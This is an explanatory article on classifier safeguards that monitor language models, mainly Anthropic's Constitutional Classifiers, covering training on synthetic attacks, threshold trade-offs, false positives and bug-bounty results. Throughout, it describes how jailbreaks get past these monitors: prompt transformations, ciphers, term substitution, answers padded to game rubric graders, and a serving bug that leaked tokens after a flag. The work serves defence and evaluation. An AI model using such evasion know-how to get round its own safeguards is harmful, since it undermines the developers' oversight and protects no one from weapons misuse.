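# Classifier safeguards trained on synthetic attacks in deployed AI systems

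## What a classifier safeguard is and how to judge one

A classifier safeguard is an AI model that monitors a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The classifier, usually the smaller of the two, reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and steps in if the content looks dangerous. AI companies use such classifiers mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, where a bad answer could do great harm. They train many of these classifiers on synthetic attacks, which are harmful requests, harmful answers and evasion attempts that a model wrote or altered to serve as training or test data.

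### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around that training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines the term formally. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer to T(P) fulfils the intent of P. Whoever judges success has to compare the answer with P rather than T(P), because the transformation may leave little of the original wording.

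*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which Anthropic introduced its method, tested how well refusal training and classifiers block disguised requests. The researchers built synthetic attacks around ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded any that failed even against a helpful-only model, an internal model trained to comply and never trained to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the remaining attacks with refusal training alone and over 95% with classifiers added. The 14% figure is a poor guide to everyday misuse, because the researchers designed these attacks to be strong. Anthropic also wrote both the training data and the test, though the test attacks used tricks that the team had kept out of training.

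More refusal training of the same kind may not close the gap. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, and the improvement did not reliably generalise, for instance from ordinary text to code. Part of the difficulty is that many jailbreaks, as Xu and colleagues observe, exploit a model's general tendency to help and to follow instructions. A chatbot needs that tendency to be useful, so a developer can't train it away.

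A separate classifier has only one job, so it needs no such tendency. Its developer can retrain it without touching the main model, and can make it stricter or looser by changing a single number. Xu and colleagues point out that a developer who fine-tunes the defence into a model has to repeat the work for every model. A separate classifier also makes attacks harder, because the attacker's disguise has to fool the classifier and still let the main model give a useful answer.

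The classifier is also a neural network, and people can still find prompts that fool it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters, and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Anthropic therefore treats classifiers as one of several layers, alongside refusal training and later analysis of misuse patterns.

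### Where the classifier looks, and what happens after a flag

An input classifier classifies the user's prompt. It can stop a bad request before the main model produces anything, but it has to predict how the model would respond to an odd or ambiguous prompt.

An output classifier checks the model's answer, often while the model is still generating it. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the classifier scores at every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful. Once the score passes a set limit, the answer stops. Some text has reached the user by then, and in 1.17% of the attacks the team ran, the cut came too late.

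An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, adopted this design because some attackers had the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones. Such an answer looks harmless on its own, but not when read with the prompt that set up the substitution.

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. The alternative is a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works for Claude Opus 5.5. A request for dual-use biology (work with both legitimate and harmful uses) goes to the older Opus 5, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. An attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no fallback.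 The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

### Why developers aim at universal jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks are of limited use. A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next, or produce an answer too vague to act on. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the large majority of harmful questions in a domain.

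Universal jailbreaks matter because they could help a non-expert carry out a complex process, such as making a chemical weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model's help must meet three conditions to make a real difference to such a person. It must be reliable, because a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. It must cover nearly every question that comes up, because the process has many steps and failure at one ends it. It must also be specific, because general knowledge is available elsewhere. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, in effect turning the guarded model into an unguarded one.

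They illustrate the effect of many steps with a small model. A novice must complete a series of steps in a row, and succeeds at each one 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Suppose the safeguards let full detail through at 60% of steps and half detail at the other 40%. The average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. Over ten steps, the novice's chance of finishing falls from about 60% without safeguards to about 7% with them. For fifty steps, the team's simulation gave a median reduction in that chance of about 100,000-fold.

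The team stresses that these numbers are an illustration. Real steps are not independent, and a novice who goes wrong can often ask again, so the model overstates how well the safeguard works. The 60% figure has the opposite effect, because it comes from the best single participant in Anthropic's first bug bounty, with all of that person's attempts pooled. Even so, a safeguard that lets some harmful answers through can still do a lot of good if the attacker needs many answers and can't check them.

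Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model Claude Fable 5, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that was very unlikely to be harmful anyway, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That seems right for a novice but less obviously right for a skilled team, which may lack only one piece of what it needs.

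Counts of universal jailbreaks from different sources are also hard to compare, because the sources define "universal" differently. In Anthropic's bounties, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to every question on a fixed list of eight or ten. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an outside test by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain.

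### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. That threshold determines two error rates, the missed-attack rate and the false-positive rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the missed-attack rate as the probability that the classifier passes a malicious request, and the benign pass rate as the probability that it passes a harmless one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks, or one minus the benign pass rate.

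Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer attacks but block more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier reduces both kinds of error. A catch rate quoted without a false-positive rate therefore means very little, because a system that blocks everything catches every attack. The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty, for example, refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

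For the version meant to be usable, Sharma and colleagues first limited false positives, or wrong refusals. They capped the increase at half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and set caps of 5% on two other sets of queries. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

A developer can also choose to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch and expected the extra refusals to annoy users.

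### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of those 10. The table compares two false-positive rates.

| Per day, hypothetical | False-positive rate 0.05% | False-positive rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught (average) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
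| Malicious requests missed (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 2% | about 0.25% |

The last row follows from the formula for the share of flags that are correct, pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. When p is one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

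The result depends heavily on p. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, assumes that about 8% of real queries are malicious and gives an example in which 44% of flags are correct. At that rate, over 99% of flags from the hypothetical classifier with the 0.05% false-positive rate would be correct. But the 8% covers all kinds of malicious queries, and requests for help with a weapon of mass destruction must be far rarer. When OpenAI sampled its users' prompts for a 2022 paper, even self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of them.

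The two rates in the table match figures published by Anthropic, but neither is strictly a false-positive rate. The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly, which Cunningham and colleagues measured on a month of real requests. The two kinds of rate are nearly equal when attacks are as rare as in the example, where a false-positive rate of 0.05% gives a flag rate of 0.051%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations. Anthropic says in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same work, that this increase was not statistically significant.

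This arithmetic means a company can't treat a single flag as proof of bad intent, which is a good reason to prefer a fallback to a ban. The 500 wrong refusals will also fall unevenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, so a chemist may be wrongly refused every week while most people never are.

The 95% is also the share of requests blocked, not the share of attackers stopped. Someone who tries twenty unrelated disguises, each with a 5% chance of success, gets at least one through about 64% of the time. That success yields one answer, and the attacker has to start again for the next question unless they have a universal jailbreak. The more informative tests therefore report how many hours or dollars it took to find a universal jailbreak.

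### Earlier classifiers

Developers were filtering text with models trained partly on synthetic data before any of these systems existed. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described OpenAI's moderation classifier for hate, violence, self-harm, harassment and sexual content. They used GPT-3 to write examples for categories with too little real data, and found that adding large amounts of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, presented a classifier from Meta that judges prompts and responses as separate tasks. People labeled its 13,997 training and test examples, but a model wrote the responses. Meta released the weights, and users could substitute their own rules by editing the classifier's instructions. Both systems covered broad categories of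 objectionable content, and neither was designed to withstand people who spend weeks looking for a universal jailbreak.

### Product feature or safety infrastructure

One way to see the classifiers the companies have built since is as product features that make particular models sellable. The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 fits this view well, because the classifiers made its general release possible. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names at the same price. Claude Fable 5, with the full set of classifiers, was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of approved partners.

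Classifiers can also be seen as safety infrastructure, with methods that carry over to new dangers, new models and other developers. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training data from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed, and Sharma and colleagues say that rewriting the rules is a way to respond to new threats. Anthropic also describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones.

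FAR.AI's outside test gives some support to each side. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They argue that the developers of the weaker systems could close the gap with methods that other developers have already published and deployed. If so, the knowledge can spread between developers, but by July 2026 it had not spread enough to protect those two models. FAR.AI tested whole systems from the outside, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers and how much from refusal training.

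The two readings lead to different expectations. If classifiers are infrastructure, a developer facing a new danger would be able to write new rules, generate new data and get a working safeguard without starting from scratch, and a rival would be able to do the same from the published work. If they are mainly a product feature, each launch would need its own effort, the protection would cover only the company's own models, and customer complaints would affect what gets blocked as much as the danger does.

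## How Anthropic trained its first classifiers on model-written data

In January 2025 Anthropic described a pair of chemical-weapons classifiers that it had built largely by writing a new set of rules. An earlier prototype covered CBRN weapons more broadly but refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues wrote a narrower set of rules, called a constitution, about chemical weapons and had a model generate training data from it. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on this data to make an input classifier and an output classifier, which guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team withheld some details for security but published the rules, the loss functions and many of the experiments.

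### Writing the rules

The rules defining harmful content are short. They cover acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1, the most restricted list in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on buying Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. Anthropic later gave an example of the distinction it wanted, saying that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals.

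The list of harmless rules is much longer. About forty of them are chemistry topics, from baking to wastewater treatment, and one allows very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. Others are everyday subjects such as gardening advice. The rest cover plainly harmful requests, such as creating a fake ID or a Ponzi scheme. These count as harmless here because the classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content, and Claude's refusal training still applies to everything else.

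In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open-weight Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations, with a prompt that asked only about cyberattacks. Given the same prompt, the trained models began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too. Martin and Roger call this overflowing, and they largely fixed it by training the models afterwards on general instructions. Anthropic's list of off-topic harms plausibly helps prevent the same problem by giving the classifier examples of harm that it should let through.

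Some of the everyday rules, including "purification of natural gas", "accessing a college laboratory" and "scaling up production of agriculture", share words with the harmful ones. This is probably meant to teach the classifier that a word like "purification" does not by itself indicate danger.

Later projects generate such lookalikes systematically. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, uses 74 open models to write pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, such as satire and questions from professionals, and uses a separate model to remove any prompts that are actually harmful.

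### From a rule to a training example

One harmless rule is "Explaining the chemistry of soap and detergent production". Anthropic's pipeline turns a rule like this into training data in five steps, illustrated below with an invented question about soap.

1. A helpful-only model writes requests that fit the rule. One might ask why soap makers need lye and what happens if they use too much.
2. A helpful-only model also writes the answers. An ordinary Claude model would refuse to write much of the data for the harmful rules.
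3. Another model looks for accidental refusals and removes them. Even a helpful-only model refuses now and then, perhaps in this case because lye is corrosive.
4. The pipeline makes altered copies, a process called augmentation. It might translate the soap question into Portuguese, paraphrase it, put different developer instructions in front of it, rewrite it in the style of a known jailbreak, or do several of these at once. The question is still about soap, so its label stays "harmless".
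5. The copies go into the training set, together with harmful examples made the same way and a fixed pool of ordinary text.

The filter in step 3 probably matters most for the harmful rules. If the pipeline labeled a polite refusal as a harmful answer, the output classifier would learn to block refusals. Sharma and colleagues warn that refusals and off-topic answers in the training data can make a classifier worse.

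The ordinary text in step 5 helps keep false positives down. Anthropic got its harmless questions from a contractor and did not use its customers' conversations.

In the prototype, the team augmented harmless examples as well as harmful ones. This was a sensible precaution because, if every role-play in the training set were an attack, the classifier could learn to block all role-play, including its many innocent uses.

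### The input classifier

The input classifier scores a conversation by completing a sentence about it. The system inserts the conversation into a template that describes the task and ends with "The dialog was". The classifier predicts whether the next words are "harmful" or "not harmful", and its score is the probability of "harmful". Fine-tuning raises that probability on harmful examples and lowers it on harmless ones.

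The template gives two grounds for a flag: information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or some other code, whatever the content. The team added the second because the output classifier receives only the answer and can't judge one written in a code that the prompt defined. The input classifier makes up for this, but it also blocks people who are only interested in ciphers.

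### The output classifier

The team gave the output classifier a value head, a small extra layer that turns the classifier's internal state at each token of an answer into a score between 0 and 1.

Take an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The training loss, which fine-tuning tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

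Here p_t is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the full answer is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p_t) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It acts as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

The team could define p_t as s_t, the value head's score at token t, or as the highest score up to that point. The choice matters because the system can't resume an answer after stopping it, so one high score ends the answer even if every later score would have been low.

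Suppose a harmless answer has four tokens, and the system stops at any score above 0.6. The table gives the loss under each definition, without the L_NTP term.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at this token | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Loss from this token's score | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.41 |
| Highest score so far | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Loss from the highest score so far | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 5.05 |

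The score at token 2 cuts the answer off by mistake. When the loss is computed from per-token scores, this counts as one bad token out of four. When it is computed from the highest score so far, which Sharma and colleagues call the cumulative maximum, the mistake counts again at every later token and the total loss roughly doubles, which is closer to what the user experiences.

The cumulative maximum also has a drawback. In the example, tokens 3 and 4 have no effect on training through their own scores, because the 0.8 at token 2 overrides them. The classifier learns from fewer positions, and training can become unstable. The team therefore began with per-token scores and shifted gradually to the maximum:

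p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 when training is three-quarters complete. When ω is 0.5, the third token in the example has p_t = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

In a separate comparison, the sentence-completion method was more accurate than a value head for both classifiers, with a larger difference for inputs. Anthropic still used a value head for outputs, despite its lower accuracy, because it made streaming simpler to build, and users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it.

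### Where attacks enter the training data

Most of the disguised attacks in the chemical-weapons classifiers' training data came from step 4, in which the pipeline rewrote harmful requests in known jailbreak styles. The prototype's training data also included new attacks that a model generated through automated red teaming.

To generate attacks, the team gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a set of forbidden questions. The model outlined a whole conversation and then filled in each stage, which produced long, multi-turn attacks. The pipeline tried the attacks on a target system and saved the successful ones, which the model could use as examples for its next attempts.

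Many of the "successful" attacks were poor training data. They drew harmful-looking text from the target but didn't get an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers score worse in tests. Training on every successful attack also made the classifiers refuse too much. The team then kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answers to the same questions asked directly.

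Automated red teaming produced only harmful examples, so the team balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" Together, the two sets generally made up less than 2% of the training data. Sharma and colleagues found that adding data from automated red teaming improved the prototype.

Sharma and colleagues left all of the automated red teaming data out of training for the chemical-weapons classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the harmless questions were too similar to the categories the new constitution forbade and made the training data noisier. The published results for those classifiers are therefore no evidence for or against training on automated red teaming, although the paper presents it as part of the general method.

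Harmless examples close to the line between harmless and harmful hurt Anthropic's classifiers, although *SingGuard-NSFA* and *Safety for Whom?* recommend them. Wrong labels may explain the difference. A near miss is useful training data if it really is harmless, but a model that writes a long "harmless" conversation about nerve agents can easily include harmful content. The example is then mislabeled as harmless, close to the line where the classifier most needs correct labels. This would explain why *Safety for Whom?* includes a filter for truly harmful prompts.

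Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, lists automated red teaming among the improvements the company had started to make. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still named it as a possible way to improve the training data.

### Results on synthetic attacks

To test the finished system, Sharma and colleagues combined tricks from the research literature, tricks from their own attempts to break earlier prototypes, and text changes such as ciphers and translation. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used tricks absent from the training augmentations. Some were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers.

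The team graded the answers against rubrics that listed the points a helpful-only model usually makes when answering the same question. A model first turned any coded answer into plain English. An attack then counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer, with a minimum of two, and another model agreed that it answered the question. Anthropic's first bug bounty required half of a typical answer. The lower threshold counts more attacks as successes, so if anything it makes the classifiers look worse.

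Anthropic's blog post reports that, across 10,000 prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The paper reports a matching result for the held-out attempts. No single trick got answers to all ten questions, which is some evidence against a universal jailbreak, at least among the tricks the team tried.

The team also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier without fine-tuning, using plain instructions, instructions to reason step by step, and instructions with 32 worked examples. Although Haiku is the smaller model, the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet did with any of these prompts. They also cost less to run.

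The narrow subject probably helped limit the rise in refusals on real traffic to 0.38 percentage points. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. New rules can extend the method to new dangers, but covering more dangers at once seems to increase refusals of harmless requests.

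The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's list prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of output. The input classifier therefore processed about 97% of the text the two classifiers read, so a cheaper way to check long inputs would save the most. Cunningham and colleagues later cut the classifiers' cost substantially.

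### Who gets refused

The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA.

GPQA questions are harder than most of what a working chemist would ask Claude, so the 26% figure doesn't predict how often a chemist would be refused. A sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations that the team drew from WildChat is a better guide. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the number of refusals.

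Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers refuse advanced questions because they don't understand the chemistry well enough. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. But they held robustness at only 20% in this comparison, while the finished system blocked 95% of attacks. Telling an expert's question from an attack may be harder for a classifier strict enough to block that many attacks.

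### Which parts of the method mattered

The team ran ablations, in which it removed or changed one ingredient and retrained the classifiers. The harmless rules had one of the largest effects. With data from these rules, robustness was over 40% higher than with the fixed pool of harmless text alone.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks, probably because the developer must limit false positives. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, which lets more attacks through. Better harmless data lowers those scores, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless rules made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

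Anthropic got the best classifiers by starting from the base version of Haiku, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Versions already trained to be harmless, or to be helpful regardless of harm, gave worse results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistant training leaves a model with existing associations about what is harmful, which makes it harder to learn the constitution's rules. For example, such a model may classify every mention of explosives as dangerous when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

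The team compared classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped substantially, and more kinds of augmentation usually helped somewhat. Adding examples to an ordinary model's prompt also helped, but each added example makes every check longer, and the prompted model never performed as well as the fine-tuned one.

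These results mostly support treating classifiers as infrastructure, because the starting model is generic and a developer can replace the rules and data used to train it for a particular danger. But writing good rules for harmless content requires knowing what customers ask. In early experiments, the team reduced false positives by identifying topics that one version refused too often, adding them to those rules and retraining. Each new danger would need its own rounds of this work.

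### What a test on synthetic attacks can show

With a large set of synthetic attacks, the team could compare classifier designs by running the same attacks against every version and seeing what each change did. Human testers couldn't easily do this, because they get tired, learn as they go and vary their attempts.

The 4.4% is much less reliable as a forecast of how real attackers would fare. The team used the same collection of attacks to choose the classifiers' thresholds and to test the classifiers. This tilts the result in the classifiers' favor, although adjusting two thresholds can't fit thousands of attacks very closely. Sharma and colleagues also recommend such test sets for "hill climbing", which means making successive changes and keeping those that raise the score. The longer a team does this, the greater the risk that its classifier will do better on the test than against real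 attacks.

The held-out attacks were also less new to the output classifier than to the input classifier, because the unfamiliar tricks were in the prompts, which the output classifier never reads. An unfamiliar prompt can still lead to a familiar kind of answer. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was also because some held-out tricks seemed to make the main model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

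A classifier may also learn how its training data look instead of what makes a request dangerous. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect in classifiers that read a model's internal activations, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, as is usual, the classifier scored an attack above a harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested it on a dataset left entirely out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%.

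Anthropic's pipeline has some protection against this because models write both the harmful and the harmless examples, so writing style alone doesn't reveal the label. The pool of ordinary text may be a gap. If people wrote much of it and models wrote all the harmful examples, a classifier could learn to treat human writing as a sign of safety and miss attacks written by people.

Outside tests of other classifiers have found large drops in accuracy on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones, while an IBM model lost only 6.5 points. There were only 145 new prompts, and many were disguised as business or research requests, so they may also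 have been harder.

A fixed list of attacks also doesn't capture how real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how much this matters for a related threat, instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. Some defences that stopped most attacks on a fixed list failed up to 50% of the time once the attacker could revise each attempt. Defences trained on generated attacks were also brittle when those attacks covered too few strategies.

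Synthetic tests can also underestimate false positives. In 2025 Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons content with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On several hundred synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic it worked well overall, but it wrongly flagged some conversations about current events in the Middle East. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

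In a public challenge that opened in February 2025, participants found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers within a week. Cunningham and colleagues later described two other kinds of attack that worked against the paired input and output classifiers.

Synthetic data can help repair a classifier's weaknesses once someone has found them. In a method Anthropic calls jailbreak proliferation, a model writes many variations on a successful attack, and the company trains a classifier on them. This greatly reduces the success of similar attacks but is less effective against unfamiliar ones.

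By May 2025 Anthropic was using the same method to protect Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. The new constitution had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the threat. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that the results of the public challenge may not hold for these classifiers. They were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they could be easier to get past.

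## Two bug bounties on the first classifiers, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic also paid people to attack its first classifiers in two bug bounties. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private bounty, which the company announced in 2024. A team of two found one within a week in the public bounty in February 2025. Anthropic had changed the classifiers, the rules and the rewards between the two bounties, so the results don't measure the same thing.

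### The private bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would pay up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, ran the program. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored their answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

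Participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the prototype classifiers, answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. The team chose questions it considered safe to share. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered, so a partial jailbreak also earned money. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could revise each report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

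Nobody recorded the participants' hours, so the team estimated them from usage logs. It divided time into equal blocks, counted the blocks in which each person sent a query, and chose the block length that made the estimates best match the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract corresponds to the bottom of that range. Participants may have exaggerated their hours in the survey, which would make the estimate too high. Even 4,720 hours averages only about 26 hours per active participant.

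### How rubric grading works

Anthropic used rubric grading to decide whom to pay, and later used it in its synthetic tests. The steps are easier to follow with a harmless question, such as how to bake a sourdough loaf.

1. A helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. Another model lists the key details in each answer by topic, and the team combines the lists into one rubric. Suppose the sourdough rubric has 12 topics, including the type of flour, how to feed the starter, the length of the first rise and the oven temperature.
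3. The team works out how many topics an average unguarded answer covers. This is usually about two-thirds of the rubric, or 8 topics here.
4. A model checks the participant's answer against the rubric. One matching phrase earns the point for a topic.
5. The answer passes if it earns at least half the unguarded average, which is 4 points here. Matching the unguarded model's detail would take 8.

This method counts details but doesn't measure whether anyone could use them. Suppose someone who can't mention sourdough asks for a very long guide to baking instead. The answer could easily cover flour, kneading, rising times and oven temperatures, and earn 4 points, without mentioning the starter that makes sourdough possible. Unlike the later tests, the bounty didn't check whether an answer addressed the original question.

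### What the participants achieved

Participants submitted 113 reports through HackerOne. The team removed those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission, which left 85. No report answered all ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five. The best participant answered six by this standard across all their reports.

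Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If all ten questions had been easy, someone might have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

The team also replayed a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against different versions of the system. Even against a helpful-only model, the prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. The rate was only slightly lower, about 14%, against a model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

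The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractical. Its robustness is therefore a poor guide to how well a usable product would resist attacks. An improved version stopped more of the bounty's attacks with far fewer false positives, but the participants had adapted their prompts to the prototype and had not attacked the improved version.

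Many of the strongest reports also exploited the grading. Participants rephrased a question until it was nearly innocent, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to touch many rubric topics. The team read these answers and judged many of them much less useful than an unguarded model's. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, which keep the harmful request explicit and work on models without classifiers.

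The scores overstate the danger of the answers that got through. But the test was also weaker, because participants spent some of their time gaming the grader instead of breaking the classifiers, and they had no financial reason to seek more than half the detail. The team acknowledges that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The team traced it to an error in the serving software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier had correctly flagged the content. That distinction would not matter to an attacker, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true of the classifiers but not quite of the system participants used. Anthropic later decided to treat jailbreaks caused by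 infrastructure failures as genuine vulnerabilities.

### Testing the model of a long process

The best participant's six questions out of ten are also the basis for Sharma and colleagues' illustration of a novice working through many steps. In that model, the average chance of success per step is 95% without safeguards and 77% with them, so for a process of N steps

reduction in the chance of finishing = (0.95 / 0.77)^N.

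For fifty steps, this gives a reduction of about 36,000-fold, compared with the paper's median of about 100,000-fold. The median should be larger than 36,000-fold because that figure uses the average chance of success, which is higher than the typical chance because a few lucky runs have far fewer half-detailed steps. In a typical run, 20 of the 50 steps have half detail and so a 50% chance of success each, which gives a reduction of (0.95 / 0.5)^20, or about 376,000-fold. The published figure lies between these two results, so it is reasonable as a rough order of magnitude.

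The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the assumption that steps are independent. The table uses the paper's probabilities for fifty steps and varies only how the steps relate to each other or how often the novice can try.

| Assumption | Finishes without safeguards | Finishes with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try at each | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |
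| Same level of detail at every step (60% chance of full, 40% of half) | 7.7% | 4.6% | about 1.7-fold |
| Independent steps, two tries at each | 88% | 0.5% | about 190-fold |
| Independent steps, three tries at each | 99% | 7.7% | about 13-fold |

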